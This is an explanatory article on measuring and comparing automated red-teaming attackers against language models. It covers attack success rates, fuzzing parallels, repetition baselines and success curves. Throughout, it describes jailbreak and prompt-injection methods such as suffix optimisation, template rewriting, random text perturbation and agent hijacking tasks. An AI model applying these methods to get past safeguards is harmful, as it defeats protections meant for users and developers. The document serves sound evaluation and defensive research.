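# How to compare automated red-teaming agents when results vary by chance and the true weaknesses are unknown

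## How automated attackers and fuzzers are run and scored

Red teaming is attacking a system to find its weaknesses before someone hostile does. For AI systems, this mostly means searching for inputs that make a model misbehave, for example by giving help it should refuse or leaking data it should protect. People did this by hand at first, and many still do. An automated red-teaming agent, or attacker for short, is a program that does this search itself. Most attackers today use a language model to write inputs, read the responses and try again.

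Developers use automated attackers to test their AI systems before release, and as they build new attackers, they need to know whether each is better than the last. In November 2026 Anthropic announced an attacker called Anvil. *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, reports that Anvil completed 118 of 124 cybersecurity tasks, against 75 for the company's best earlier system on a similar budget. Luck is unlikely to explain a gap of 43 tasks, but it could explain a gap of five, because attackers and the systems they attack both behave partly at random, and a second run would give different totals. The totals also don't measure how many weaknesses both attackers missed, since nobody has a list of the true weaknesses. Software testers met both problems years earlier with fuzzers, which are programs that send large numbers of semi-random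 inputs to other software to make it crash.

### One run of an automated attacker

Each run starts with a goal, which is a specific misbehaviour the attacker tries to cause. For example, *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker that OpenAI trained to find prompt injections, which are instructions planted in material that an AI agent reads while working for someone else. One goal might be to make the agent send simulated private data to an outsider.

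The target is the whole system under attack. It includes the model, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the sampling settings that control how randomly the model picks its words, and safeguards such as a filter that blocks suspicious requests. A tester who changes any of these is testing a different target, even if the model's name stays the same.

GPT-Red writes a candidate attack into a file and submits it. The surrounding software inserts the text in a fixed place, such as one search result, and lets the target continue. GPT-Red then receives a record of what the target did, often with feedback from other models on how close the attack came to succeeding. It edits the file and tries again. The run stops when GPT-Red submits an attack as final or when time runs out. During training, the OpenAI team rewards only that last submission, and gives no reward if the attack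 broke the rules, for example by altering something a real outsider could not reach.

An attempt is one input or conversation sent to the target and then judged. A run, or trial, is one complete execution of the attacker from a fresh start, and it may contain one attempt or thousands. The budget is the limit on what the attacker may use during a run, measured in attempts, tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), computation, money or time.

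Attackers differ in how much they carry over from one attempt to the next. In the method of *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (2023), an early example, the attacking model receives the full history of its earlier tries, while the target receives each input without any record of earlier ones. Wallace and colleagues found that, with the same number of queries, a model succeeded more often when it revised its tries in sequence than when it made them independently. Using this history also makes the attempts within a run depend on one another, so a tester cannot treat a run of 30 attempts as 30 separate experiments.

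A judge decides whether each attempt worked. The judge can be a person, a fixed rule or another model. In *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming* (2026), the choice depends on the attacker's goal. If the goal is to extract a hidden prompt, a rule is enough, and the software looks for eight consecutive units of text that match a known prompt. If the goal is to make the target violate a written policy, a language model grades the response against that policy.

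The usual score is the attack success rate: the share of goals counted as achieved under a stated number of attempts and a stated judge. Wallace and colleagues report it this way, as the percentage of test cases in which at least one attack succeeded, plotted against the number of queries. Other researchers use the same name for something else. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, an early attempt to standardise such tests, defined the rate for a single misbehaviour $y$ as

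$$\mathrm{ASR}(y,g,f)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c\big(f_T(x_i),\,y\big)$$

where the attacker $g$ produces $N$ inputs $x_1,\dots,x_N$, the target $f$ answers each with up to $T$ tokens, and the judge $c$ returns 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. That is a share of inputs. An attacker that makes ten tries at every goal and lands exactly one of them scores 100% by the count of goals and 10% by the count of inputs.

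The same split appears in contests between people. Gray Swan, a company that runs public red-teaming competitions, counts each message to a model as an attempt. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists 5.7 million attempts by human red-teamers in a November 2026 contest, and 2.8% of those attempts broke the model's safeguards. But 1,179 of the 4,508 participants, or 26%, broke them at least once.

Whichever way testers count, the measured rate describes only the attempts they made. They usually want to know something broader, such as the chance that the attacker would achieve a new goal of the same kind. Statisticians call that quantity the estimand, and the measured rate is an estimate of it. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that comparing two success rates means comparing two estimands, whether or not anyone has stated what they are.

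### The loop inside a fuzzer

Fuzzing dates from 1990. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (Klees, Ruef and colleagues, 2018) summarizes modern fuzzers as a single loop. The fuzzer starts with a collection of inputs, such as a few valid image files for a program that opens images. It chooses one, mutates it by changing some of its contents, and runs the program on the result. If something interesting happens, it keeps the mutated input for later rounds. It repeats these steps until it reaches a set goal or a time limit.

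Many fuzzers also record which branches of the program's code each input reaches. They treat an input as interesting and keep it if it reaches new branches, even if the program doesn't crash. The amount of code reached is a coverage proxy, a measure of how much the search has explored, used in place of a count of weaknesses. Other fuzzers detect only whether the program crashed.

| Step | Fuzzer | Automated attacker |
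|---|---|---|
| Start | Sample files or an empty input | A goal, often with example attacks or hints |
| Choose | Pick a stored input | Pick an earlier attempt or a new approach |
| Mutate | Alter some of its contents | Rewrite it, usually with a language model |
| Execute | Run the program on it | Send it to the target |
| Observe | Crash or no crash, sometimes code reached | The response and the judge's verdict |
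| Keep | Inputs that produced something new | Successful attacks, or the whole history |
| Stop | At a crash, another set goal or a time limit | At a success or when the budget runs out |

For both fuzzers and automated attackers, the stopping rule affects what a run can show. Klees and colleagues note that the fuzzer libFuzzer stops by default at its first crash, while AFL, another fuzzer, keeps looking for different ones. An attacker that stops at its first success likewise shows that a weakness exists, but not how many there are.

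Fuzzing papers call a starting input a "seed". This is different from a random seed, which is the number that fixes a program's random choices in one run.

*LLM-Fuzzer* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) applied the fuzzing loop to language models almost step for step. It started with 77 human-written jailbreak templates, which are reusable texts meant to get a model to answer a question it would otherwise refuse. The program picked a template, had a language model rewrite it, inserted a forbidden question and sent the result to the target. If the judge classified the response as harmful, the program added the new template to the pool. The rewriting needed a language model because a traditional fuzzer's random edits tend to turn sentences into nonsense.

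For one experiment, Yu and colleagues chose 100 questions for which none of the 77 original templates worked against either of two target models, both now outdated. They allowed up to 500 queries per question and target, stopped at the first success, and recorded a failure if the queries ran out. A trial of an attacker can look much the same today, but the way attackers choose and produce each attempt has changed more. LLM-Fuzzer used a separate algorithm to choose templates and a fixed set of five operations to rewrite them, whereas in GPT-Red a single model reasons about its earlier attempts and decides what to try next.

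### Where the likeness fails

Anyone can check a crash found by a fuzzer, because the fuzzer saves the input that caused it and a developer can run the program on that input and see it fail. Developers may still disagree about whether the bug matters.

Whether an answer is harmful is a matter of judgment. Yu and colleagues found problems with every judging method that earlier researchers had used. Human review was too slow for a search that produces thousands of responses, for example, and matching stock refusal phrases was inaccurate. They instead trained a classifier on 7,700 responses that they labelled themselves, which took four researchers about three days. The classifier agreed with their labels on 96% of the responses held back from training. Automatic judging can be far less reliable. In *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (2026), which tests whether models behave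 as their documentation claims, human checkers confirmed only 19 of 312 automatically flagged failures.

Testers who can only send text to a model and read its replies also lack a coverage signal. An ordinary fuzzer tracks which code branches it has reached, so it can measure progress long before anything crashes. Without that signal, Yu and colleagues had to guide their search by the judge's verdicts alone.

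Attacks on language models are also less repeatable than crashes in conventional programs. An input that crashed a program once will usually crash it again, although the program's behaviour can depend on the clock or on shared files. A language model normally draws each word from a range of likely ones, so it can refuse a prompt on one try and comply on the next. To account for this, the tester in *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming* (2025) repeats each attack word for word many times and records the share of successes, so an attack has a probability of working instead of a yes or a no. Mazeika and colleagues avoided the issue by assuming that the target always picks its most likely next word. This saves a great deal of computation but leaves out the variation that users of an ordinary chatbot see.

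The attacker also adds randomness. In *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves*, Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues (2026) point out that small early differences in what an agent does can lead to very different results on the same task. They criticize most benchmarks for publishing only a single run or an average, which hides this variation.

### What fuzzing researchers found in their own field

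Randomness was an old problem for fuzzing, and one might expect the field to have had it under control. Klees and colleagues checked. They collected 32 papers from 2012 to 2018 that proposed improvements to fuzzers, and examined how each had shown that its fuzzer was better. They found a problem in every one. Their recipe for a sound comparison has five parts, and the survey turned up trouble with most of them:

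- A baseline, meaning an existing fuzzer that is worth beating. AFL served in 14 of the 32 papers.
- A varied sample of target programs. The median paper used seven real-world programs, and the papers overlapped so little that readers could hardly compare results between them.
- A measure of performance, ideally the number of bugs found. Only about a quarter of the papers counted bugs directly. Most counted crashing inputs and then used a rule of thumb to weed out duplicates.
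- Sensible settings, above all the starting inputs and the length of a run. Eleven papers used runs of less than five or six hours, and most treated the choice of starting inputs casually.
- Repeated runs and a statistical test, which is a calculation of how often chance alone would produce a difference as large as the observed one. Nearly three-fifths of the papers seem to have compared single runs.

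Klees and colleagues ran more than 50,000 hours of their own computation to test whether these shortcuts affect results, and found that departing from the recipe could easily lead to the wrong conclusion.

The paper became the standard reference on the subject, but researchers were slow to follow it. In *SoK*, Schloegel, Bars and colleagues (2024) examined 150 fuzzing papers from 2018 to 2023, drawn at random from 289 at leading conferences. Of these, 63% used no statistical test, 73% gave no measure of uncertainty, and 55% used fewer than ten runs in at least one experiment. They also tried to reproduce eight papers and could not fully confirm the claims. They had chosen those eight because something in the evaluation drew their attention, so the failures are better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it does.

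Early results from research on AI attackers were also hard to compare. In 2024, Mazeika and colleagues found at least nine different evaluation set-ups in a handful of earlier papers, which overlapped so little that nobody could rank the methods.

### Attackers A and B

Suppose a company tests two attackers, A and B, on the same 100 goals, with the same target and judge. Each attacker gets one run per goal with at most 50 attempts, and the run stops at the first success. A achieves 62 goals and B achieves 54.

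| Invented result | B succeeds | B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A succeeds | 45 | 17 | 62 |
| A fails | 9 | 29 | 38 |
| Total | 54 | 46 | 100 |

A leads by eight goals and may well be the stronger attacker. But B succeeded on nine goals where A failed, and the lead might shrink or reverse if the company repeated the test, allowed 500 attempts instead of 50, or used a different judge. A may also have started with example attacks that happened to suit this target.

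The company also wants to know which weaknesses remain unfound, but the table is of limited help. Both attackers failed on the same 29 goals. The target may be sound on those goals, or an attacker might have succeeded with more than 50 attempts. A's 62 successes could come from dozens of distinct weaknesses or only two or three, where a distinct weakness is one underlying flaw, however many successful attempts expose it. The table also omits any flaw that matters only for a goal outside the 100 tested.

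When a target's true weaknesses are unknown, testers can use a planted weakness, which is a flaw they add on purpose or a known case they hold back, and check whether the attacker finds it. Without one, they have to infer what remains unfound from what has been found. For instance, they can estimate the discovery probability, the chance that the next attempt exposes a weakness nobody has seen before. This probability could still be high after attacker A's run even if A is much stronger than attacker B, because A only needs more successes than B to beat it, and B may have missed most of the weaknesses.

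## What an attack success rate measures and when two rates are comparable

In the invented test, attacker A achieved 62 of the 100 goals and B achieved 54. Calling A the stronger attacker is a bigger claim, because it also covers goals and runs outside the test. Chouldechova and colleagues illustrate the difference with a clinical trial. Suppose that 65% of patients on a new treatment are alive after three years, against 40% on the standard one. Those figures describe the patients in the trial. Researchers who conclude that the treatment improves survival are inferring something about future patients. If they call it superior, they have also decided that three-year survival is the right measure, regardless of side effects or price.

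Now suppose the researchers had followed one group for two years and the other for three. The comparison would be useless. Even if recruiting more patients made each percentage more precise, the two would still measure outcomes over different periods. Chouldechova and colleagues doubt that any reasonable medical study would make this kind of comparison, but they argue that studies of attacks on AI systems commonly do.

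### How a threat model fixes the estimand

In computer security, a threat model sets out what an attacker wants and what it is able to do. Chouldechova and colleagues use a more formal version with three parts:

- The success criterion, $s$, settles whether a given response to a given goal counts as misbehaviour. It is an ideal, like the ruling of an expert who knows the policy perfectly. The judge in a real test is an imperfect stand-in for it.
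- The goal distribution, $\mathcal{D}$, is the whole population of goals that the tester cares about. The goals in the test are supposed to be a sample from it.
- The conditions, $\mathcal{C}$, cover whatever else constrains the attack, such as the target's settings, what the attacker knows about the target and how much it may spend.

The tester also needs a rule for turning several attempts into one verdict on a goal. If a goal counts as achieved when at least one of $K$ attempts succeeds, the estimand is

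$$\alpha=\Pr_{G\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\,s(R_k,G)=1\ \text{for at least one}\ k\le K\,\big]$$

where $G$ is a goal drawn at random from $\mathcal{D}$, and $R_1,\dots,R_K$ are the target's responses under the conditions $\mathcal{C}$. For attacker A, the measured 62% estimates the chance of achieving a new goal from the same source within 50 attempts on the same target.

The company might instead want to know how A would do if it ran again on the same 100 goals. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in February 2026, draws this distinction for ordinary question-and-answer tests. It treats performance on a fixed set of questions and performance on the wider population of similar questions as separate estimands. Estimates for the wider population are more uncertain because they also depend on which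 questions happened to be in the test. Two models can therefore differ clearly on the fixed set while the evidence about the wider population remains inconclusive.

The rule for combining attempts is easy to overlook. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives an example from Anthropic's model card for Claude 2. The card reports harmful results for four of 328 prompts, but Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all. Users receive responses, so the share of harmful responses is arguably the figure that matters to them, but readers can't calculate it because the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses.

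The conditions can matter as much as the choice of attacker. VentureBeat reported Anthropic's February 2026 figures for prompt injections against Claude Opus 4.6. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts worked. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Much smaller differences also matter. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) ran one attack on one version of Llama 3.1 and varied only technical details, such as how the software formatted the conversation. The success rate ranged from 71% to 85% among set-ups that a careful researcher might choose, and fell to 47% when they left out the system message.

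Chouldechova and colleagues give two conditions that together make two rates comparable. Conceptual coherence means that the estimands are worth comparing because a difference between them would bear on the claim. Measurement validity means that each rate accurately measures its estimand. If someone defined misbehaviour as any response containing the word "hibiscus", they could measure it perfectly for two attackers, but the result would be irrelevant to safety.

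Neither condition requires identical tests. To compare toxic speech in English and French, for example, testers need a common definition but different inputs. Identical tests can also mislead, such as when a developer has trained one of the two targets on the test questions.

### Why more attempts raise the rate

Suppose that each attempt at a goal succeeds with probability $p$, and that the attempts are independent. One attempt fails with probability $1-p$, so all $K$ attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^K$. The chance of at least one success is therefore

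$$1-(1-p)^K$$

If $p$ is 1%, ten attempts give a chance of about 10%, and 50 attempts give about 39%. With 392 attempts it is

$$1-0.99^{392}\approx 0.98$$

The attack is no more effective on its last attempt than on its first. It has simply had 392 chances.

The formula assumes independent attempts, so it doesn't fit attackers that learn from their failures. It also applies to one goal at a time, not to an average over many, because goals differ in difficulty. For example, suppose an attacker succeeds in 20% of its attempts at each of two goals. After 49 independent attempts at each, it will almost certainly have achieved both. If it instead succeeds in 40% of its attempts at one goal and never at the other, the average is still 20%, but it can't achieve more than half the goals, however many attempts it makes.

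For this reason, putting an average rate into the formula usually gives too high an answer. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reports a test in which single attempts against OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time. The formula gives 38% for 15 attempts, but the measured rate was 20.0%. For Claude Opus 5, the single-attempt rate was 0.2%, from which the formula gives 3.0%, but the measured rate was 2.0%. The gap was larger in NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, where staff tried to hijack an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet using five malicious tasks of very unequal difficulty. Repeating each attack 25 times raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%, whereas the formula predicts almost 100%.

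### Generation Exploitation against GCG

Chouldechova and colleagues' main example compares two attack methods from 2023. Greedy Coordinate Gradient, or GCG, adds a string of characters to the end of a forbidden request. It uses the target's internal calculations to adjust that string over hundreds of steps, making the target more likely to comply. Generation Exploitation leaves the request unchanged and alters the target's sampling settings, such as temperature, which controls how readily a model picks less likely words. The researchers who devised Generation Exploitation tested both methods on Meta's Llama 2 13B Chat. They reported a success rate of 0.89 for their own method and 0.31 for GCG, and concluded that theirs was more effective.

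The two numbers came from different procedures. For GCG, the researchers ran 500 steps on each request, took the final string and generated a single response. For Generation Exploitation, they tried 49 combinations of settings and sampled eight responses from each, which makes 392 responses per request. A scoring model picked the most promising response, and the judge ruled on that one. When Chouldechova and colleagues reran the method, picking a response this way gave only slightly lower rates than letting the judge look at every response. The two estimands are therefore roughly

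$$\alpha_{\mathrm{GCG}}=\Pr[\text{the one response succeeds}]$$

$$\alpha_{\mathrm{GE}}=\Pr[\text{at least one of 392 responses succeeds}]$$

A request with a 1% chance of success per response would almost always count as a failure for GCG and a success for Generation Exploitation. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer test that takes 392 of the 500 strings GCG produces as it runs and counts a success if any of them works.

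None of this shows that GCG is the better method. A defender of the original comparison could say that generating 392 responses takes much less computing time than 500 steps of optimisation, and that this matters to real attackers. *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) provides some evidence for this. On its 160 questions, Generation Exploitation with 50 responses per question took 341 minutes on average, while GCG took 2,162. Generation Exploitation's lead was also much smaller than in the original comparison, at 0.72 against 0.56 on the smaller Llama 2 7B Chat, although the questions and the judge were different too. Success at equal computing time is a good estimand, but researchers who want to compare it have to give both methods equal time and say that they did.

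Chouldechova and colleagues also tested whether the sampling settings affected the success rate. They sampled 49 responses to each of 100 requests under every combination of settings. On Llama 2 13B Chat, the success rate for a single response stayed near 0.2 under almost all settings, rising only at the highest temperatures. The rate for the best of 49 responses climbed steadily as sampling became more random. The settings therefore helped the attack, but mostly in combination with many tries. Higher temperatures made many requests less likely to succeed, but gave a small chance to others that had practically none. These changes roughly cancelled out in the average for a single response. Over 49 tries, however, a 5% chance per response becomes a 92% chance of at least one success.

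### Asking again as a baseline

If repetition alone can raise the success rate this much, a new attack method ought to beat plain repetition. Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreak methods on eight models. As a baseline, they asked each model the unaltered questions and took one response to each. On Llama 2 7B Chat, the success rate was 0.31 for the baseline and 0.88 for the best method, LAA. LAA starts from a prompt template and searches at random for a suffix that makes the template work.

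Chouldechova and colleagues interpret the study by Chu and colleagues as giving each jailbreak method about 50 tries per question. When they also gave the unaltered questions 50 tries, at a temperature of 2.0, the success rate was 0.83. Most of the apparent improvement from 0.31 to 0.88 might therefore come from the number of tries. However, they used a different judge from Chu and colleagues, so the remaining five-point gap could overstate or understate the real difference. A temperature of 2.0 is also very high, which can produce gibberish that a lenient judge accepts, and an outside attacker may be unable to set it.

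In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test at a temperature of 0.8, the default in Ollama, a program for running models locally. They sent 50 unaltered harmful requests to Llama 2 7B Chat. With one response per request, none succeeded under any of their three judging methods. With 100 responses per request, the success rate was 50%, 80% or 100%, depending on the judging method, and about 42% based on an informal reading of the responses.

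Under the judge that gave 50%, the best of eight jailbreak methods in the same study reached only 30% on this model. This doesn't show that repetition is the stronger attack, because it had 100 responses per request and the jailbreak method had one. Comparing the two rates directly would repeat the Generation Exploitation mistake in reverse.

In the invented test, suppose the plain request gets through 2% of the time on every goal. A program that just repeated it 50 times for each goal would achieve about 64 goals on average, slightly more than attacker A. The company can't tell how much of A's score reflects skill until it runs that program too.

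More specific names than "attack success rate" don't always help. "Top-1", for example, sounds precise but has more than one meaning. Chouldechova and colleagues sort the common versions of the rate roughly as follows:

| Quantity | When a goal counts as achieved |
|---|---|
| One response | The only response succeeds |
| Best of several responses | At least one response to the same request succeeds |
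| Best of several settings | The request succeeds under at least one combination of sampling settings |
| Best of several rewrites | At least one rewritten version of the request succeeds |
| Best single template, old goals | The template that did best on these same goals succeeds |
| Best single template, new goals | A template chosen on other goals succeeds |

Llama 2 dates from 2023, so 0.83 and 0.88 are not a guide to current models, but the number of attempts still matters when comparing rates. In a Gray Swan test quoted by Schneier on Security, attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded 0.5% of the time with one attempt and 5.5% with 15. Attacks on the newer Opus 5 succeeded 2.0% of the time with 15 attempts. Comparing the 0.5% with the 2.0% would make the newer model look four times worse, although its rate was lower when both models faced 15 attempts.

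Readers of developers' own reports could easily make this mistake. VentureBeat compared safety documents and found that Anthropic's May 2026 report on Opus 4.8 gave prompt-injection results for 1, 10 and 100 attempts on one test and for 1 and 200 on others. OpenAI's report on GPT-5.5 gave a single score, from an internal test of known attacks.

### Goals that violate no policy

Two rates can have the same estimand and still measure it badly. For example, the judge may make more mistakes on one attacker's results than on another's, or some goals may not belong to the subject the test is meant to cover. Social scientists call this second problem a lack of content validity. A test of harmful requests has this problem if many of the requests are harmless.

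Chu and colleagues had two people check that each of their 160 questions violated a usage policy. But when they asked the eight models these questions without any attack, the average success rate was 0.83 for adult content, 0.86 for political activities and 0.94 for a category about disclosing the use of AI. Either the models were very unsafe in these areas, or the questions were flawed.

One question in the adult category asks how creators of adult content manage their online presence, and Chouldechova and colleagues found no reasonable reading of the policies that an answer would violate. They also compared the ten political questions with the OpenAI policy that was probably in force at the time. Complying would clearly have broken the policy for one question, which Llama 3 refused, and clearly not for two. The other seven were borderline. Many of the questions ask only whether the model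 *can* do something forbidden, so a model could answer yes and ask for details without having written any campaign material.

Chu and colleagues presented their high political scores as evidence that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed to respect OpenAI's explicit ban. Chouldechova and colleagues call that conclusion misleading. The count by Chouldechova and colleagues also depends on judgment, because the policy forbids "facilitating" political campaigning, and a strict reader might say that general advice does so. But even on a strict reading, the questions are poor evidence of how well the ban works.

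The same problem affects AdvBench, a widely used collection of harmful requests. Beyer and colleagues point out that it includes questions about drugs that are illegal only in some places, and that some developers may be happy for their models to answer these questions. Researchers also tend to test on only part of a collection, so two papers that name the same collection may have tested different goals. Beyer and colleagues list papers that used 40, 50, 100 or 159 goals, and say that authors often document the selection badly or not at all.

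Harmless goals distort comparisons between attackers as well as between targets. In the invented test, A and B both succeeded on 45 goals. Suppose 40 of these were questions the target would answer for anyone. Without them, A has 22 successes out of 60 and B has 14, or 36.7% against 23.3%. A's lead grows from eight percentage points to about 13.

An attack can lower the success rate on harmless questions. In Chu and colleagues' category about disclosing AI use, plain questions succeeded 94% of the time, while the jailbreak methods averaged 64%. This is probably because some methods encode the question or translate it into a language such as Zulu, which several of the models handled badly. A low score caused by a garbled question has little to do with the target's safeguards.

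### Three claims that need different evidence

A team that has run an automated attacker might want to claim that a weakness exists, that the attacker finds weaknesses more often than another attacker, or that it is better than the other for a particular purpose.

To show that a weakness exists, a team needs only one success, not a success rate, provided that the response really is misbehaviour. Chouldechova and colleagues say their criticism of success rates doesn't cover red teaming meant as an "existence proof", which produces examples of bad behaviour and finds problems nobody had thought of. A developer who learns that an agent can leak its user's files can start on a fix without knowing whether the attack works 2% or 20% of the time.

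The success criterion still matters, though, because with the political questions above, an attacker could have produced a long list of "weaknesses" that broke no rule. As Nguyen and colleagues note, a single success also doesn't show how consistently an attack works or how much effort it takes, both of which a developer would want to know when deciding which flaw to fix first.

Showing that one attacker finds weaknesses more often than another requires success rates with matching estimands, valid goals and a judge that treats both attackers alike. The difference between the rates also has to be larger than chance would produce. The figures of 0.89 and 0.31 were meant to support this kind of claim, but their estimands didn't match, so the comparison fails whether or not chance could explain the difference.

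Which attacker is better depends on what it is used for. The five malicious tasks in NIST's hijacking test ranged from sending a harmless email to a stranger to emailing out the user's five largest files, deleting the originals and sending a ransom note. For a team with a week to find serious flaws before release, an attacker with a lower average success rate could be more useful if it succeeds at stealing the files.

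Kaur considers a different purpose, deciding whether a target is acceptably safe. If an attacker succeeds against 90% of unsafe targets and 10% of acceptably safe ones, a failed run is good evidence of safety, because failure is nine times as likely with a safe target as with an unsafe one. If a second attacker succeeds against 90% of unsafe targets and 85% of safe ones, its failures are much weaker evidence, because they are only 1.5 times as likely with a safe target. Testers who ran both attackers only on unsafe targets would see the same 90% success rate. To tell the attackers apart, they would also have to run both on targets they already had good reason to consider safe.

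## How rankings change with attempts, time and cost

Giving two attackers the same number of attempts makes their success rates easier to compare, but the tester still has to choose that number, and the choice can decide which attacker wins. To see how, take a new set of invented figures for attackers A and B. A has a 10% chance of success per attempt on every one of the 100 goals. B has a 50% chance on 30 of the goals and no chance on the other 70. If all attempts are independent, the expected success rates within $N$ attempts are

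$$\text{A: } 1-0.9^N \qquad\qquad \text{B: } 0.3\,(1-0.5^N)$$

| Attempts per goal (invented) | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 15% |
| 2 | 19% | 22.5% |
| 3 | 27.1% | 26.3% |
| 5 | 41.0% | 29.1% |
| 10 | 65.1% | 30.0% |

B leads at one and two attempts, and A leads from three onwards. B is therefore more dangerous if the target locks users out after one failure, and A is more dangerous if the target never locks users out. A success curve, which plots the success rate against the number of attempts, shows both rankings. If one attacker's curve is higher at every budget that matters, a tester can fairly call that attacker stronger. If the curves cross, a single number can't show that the ranking changes with the budget.

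### Crossings in real tests

*Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tracked the success rates of 11 attackers over up to 100 calls to the target per goal, counting each response from the target as one call. TAP uses a language model to grow and prune a tree of candidate prompts, while Best-of-N repeatedly makes random changes to the letters of the request. Against Llama 3.1 8B, TAP had succeeded on 60.5% of the 200 goals after five calls and Best-of-N on 43.5%. After 100 calls, Best-of-N was ahead, with 96.0% to TAP's 91.5%. The evidence for TAP's early lead is stronger, because that lead was 34 goals and Best-of-N's later lead was only nine.

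*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar reversal. Against GPT-4.1-mini, random text changes started out behind ADV-LLM, a model trained to write suffixes for forbidden requests. By 15 attempts the random changes were ahead, and after 1,000 they led 92.6% to 75.2%.

CodeAttack, another of the attackers that He and colleagues tested, consists of eight fixed templates. They set the target to always give the same answer to the same prompt, so CodeAttack's success rate could not rise after its eighth call. But one of its templates alone succeeded on 62% of the goals against Llama 3.1 8B, and Best-of-N needed more than ten calls to catch up.

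Fuzzing researchers usually set the budget in hours, and the ranking can reverse there too. Klees and colleagues ran AFL and AFLFast, a modified version of it, on nm, a small program that lists the names defined in a compiled file. Both fuzzers started from the same three sample files. After six hours, AFLFast had found a median of four crashes, while none of the AFL runs had found any. After 24 hours, AFL was ahead by 14 to eight. Both differences were too large to put down to chance. (The paper's introduction describes the reversal the other way round, but the detailed results and the plot agree on this version.)

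Bugs often cluster in one part of a program, so a fuzzer may find nothing for hours and then many crashes at once. On the image converter gif2png, the median AFL run had found no crashes after 13 hours but 39 after 24 hours. Klees and colleagues therefore recommend running fuzzers for at least 24 hours and plotting performance over time, which also shows the results at shorter times. They note that short runs are more useful in some settings, such as overnight tests during development. Automated attacks on AI systems can also start slowly. AutoDAN-Turbo spends its first rounds building up a stock of strategies, so it looks weak in a very short test.

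### When the budget changes the search

In the crossings above, each attacker's method stayed the same and only the cut-off changed. Nguyen and colleagues found a bigger reversal, but it is harder to interpret. They compared two attackers on 50 goals against Vicuna 7B, an older open model. DeepInception, which wraps the request in a science-fiction story, got one response per goal. Rewriting, which has the target model itself rephrase the request, ran five separate search streams of up to five rounds each, so it got up to 25 responses per goal. Rewriting scored 64% and DeepInception scored 32%.

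They then gave DeepInception five responses per goal and cut rewriting to a single stream of up to five rounds. DeepInception's rate rose to 66% and rewriting's fell to 16%, so rewriting went from leading by 32 points to trailing by 50.

The swing could come from having fewer responses or from losing four of rewriting's five starting points, because the cut did both. Each round builds on the one before, so a single stream that goes wrong early may never recover. Nguyen and colleagues say that their experiment can't separate the two effects. A version with five streams of one round each would have helped, because it also produces five responses but keeps all five starting points. They also ran the experiment only once, so some of the swing could be luck.

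### Estimating the curve from stored attempts

Testers don't need a separate experiment for every point on a success curve. Suppose an attacker makes $M$ independent attempts at a goal, and the tester stores and judges all of them. If $c$ of them succeeded, then $N$ attempts picked at random from the $M$ contain at least one success with probability

$$1-\binom{M-c}{N}\Big/\binom{M}{N}$$

where $\binom{M}{N}$ is the number of ways to choose $N$ attempts from $M$. Averaging this over the goals gives an estimate of the success rate within $N$ attempts, for any $N$ up to $M$. The formula comes from research on code generation, where it estimates the chance that at least one of several generated programs works. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, applied it to 10,000 attempts per goal.

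For example, with two successes in $M=100$ attempts, the estimate for $N=10$ attempts is 19.1%. Putting the observed 2% success rate into $1-(1-p)^N$ instead gives 18.3%. This shortcut gives estimates that are too low on average, and the error grows as $N$ gets larger relative to $M$.

The formula treats the stored attempts as interchangeable, which is wrong when some are near-duplicates. An attacker might write ten prompts and send ten slightly altered copies of each before moving on to the next. If one prompt works in all ten copies and the other nine always fail, the 100 attempts hold only about as much information as ten. With ten successes in 100 attempts, the formula gives a 67% chance of at least one success in ten attempts. But the attacker's first ten attempts are all copies of one prompt, so if the order of the prompts is random, the true chance is 10%.

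Attackers that learn from their failures cause a similar problem. Suppose one fails 40 times while learning about the target, then succeeds on each of the next ten attempts. Its true chance of succeeding within ten attempts is zero, but the formula gives 92% because most random samples of ten attempts include at least one of the late successes.

Both problems disappear if the tester records the number of the first successful attempt on each goal. The success rate within $N$ attempts is then the share of goals with a first success by attempt $N$. This also works for runs that stop at the first success, where the formula doesn't work. However, the estimate is noisier, because each run supplies only one ordering of the attempts. It also assumes that the attacker would have made the same first $N$ attempts with a smaller budget. An attacker that plans its search around its budget, for example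 by choosing how many streams to open, needs a separate run at each budget.

Attempts can also come in groups even when the attacker doesn't learn. Biroli distinguishes the number of altered prompts from the number of responses drawn from each. In Biroli's model, a second response to the same prompt is worth nearly as much as a new prompt, but further responses are worth less and less because a prompt that works badly keeps working badly. So a thousand prompts with one response each is a different test from ten prompts with a hundred responses each.

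### Forecasting beyond the attempts made

A company that can make only 100 attempts per goal may worry about an outsider who will make 1,000. The formula for stored attempts only covers up to $M$ attempts. The shortcut $1-(1-p)^N$ works for any $N$, but it gives a zero chance of success to any goal that had no successes in the first 100 attempts, however large $N$ is. Some of those goals may have a one in 500 chance of success per attempt, and 1,000 attempts would probably achieve them.

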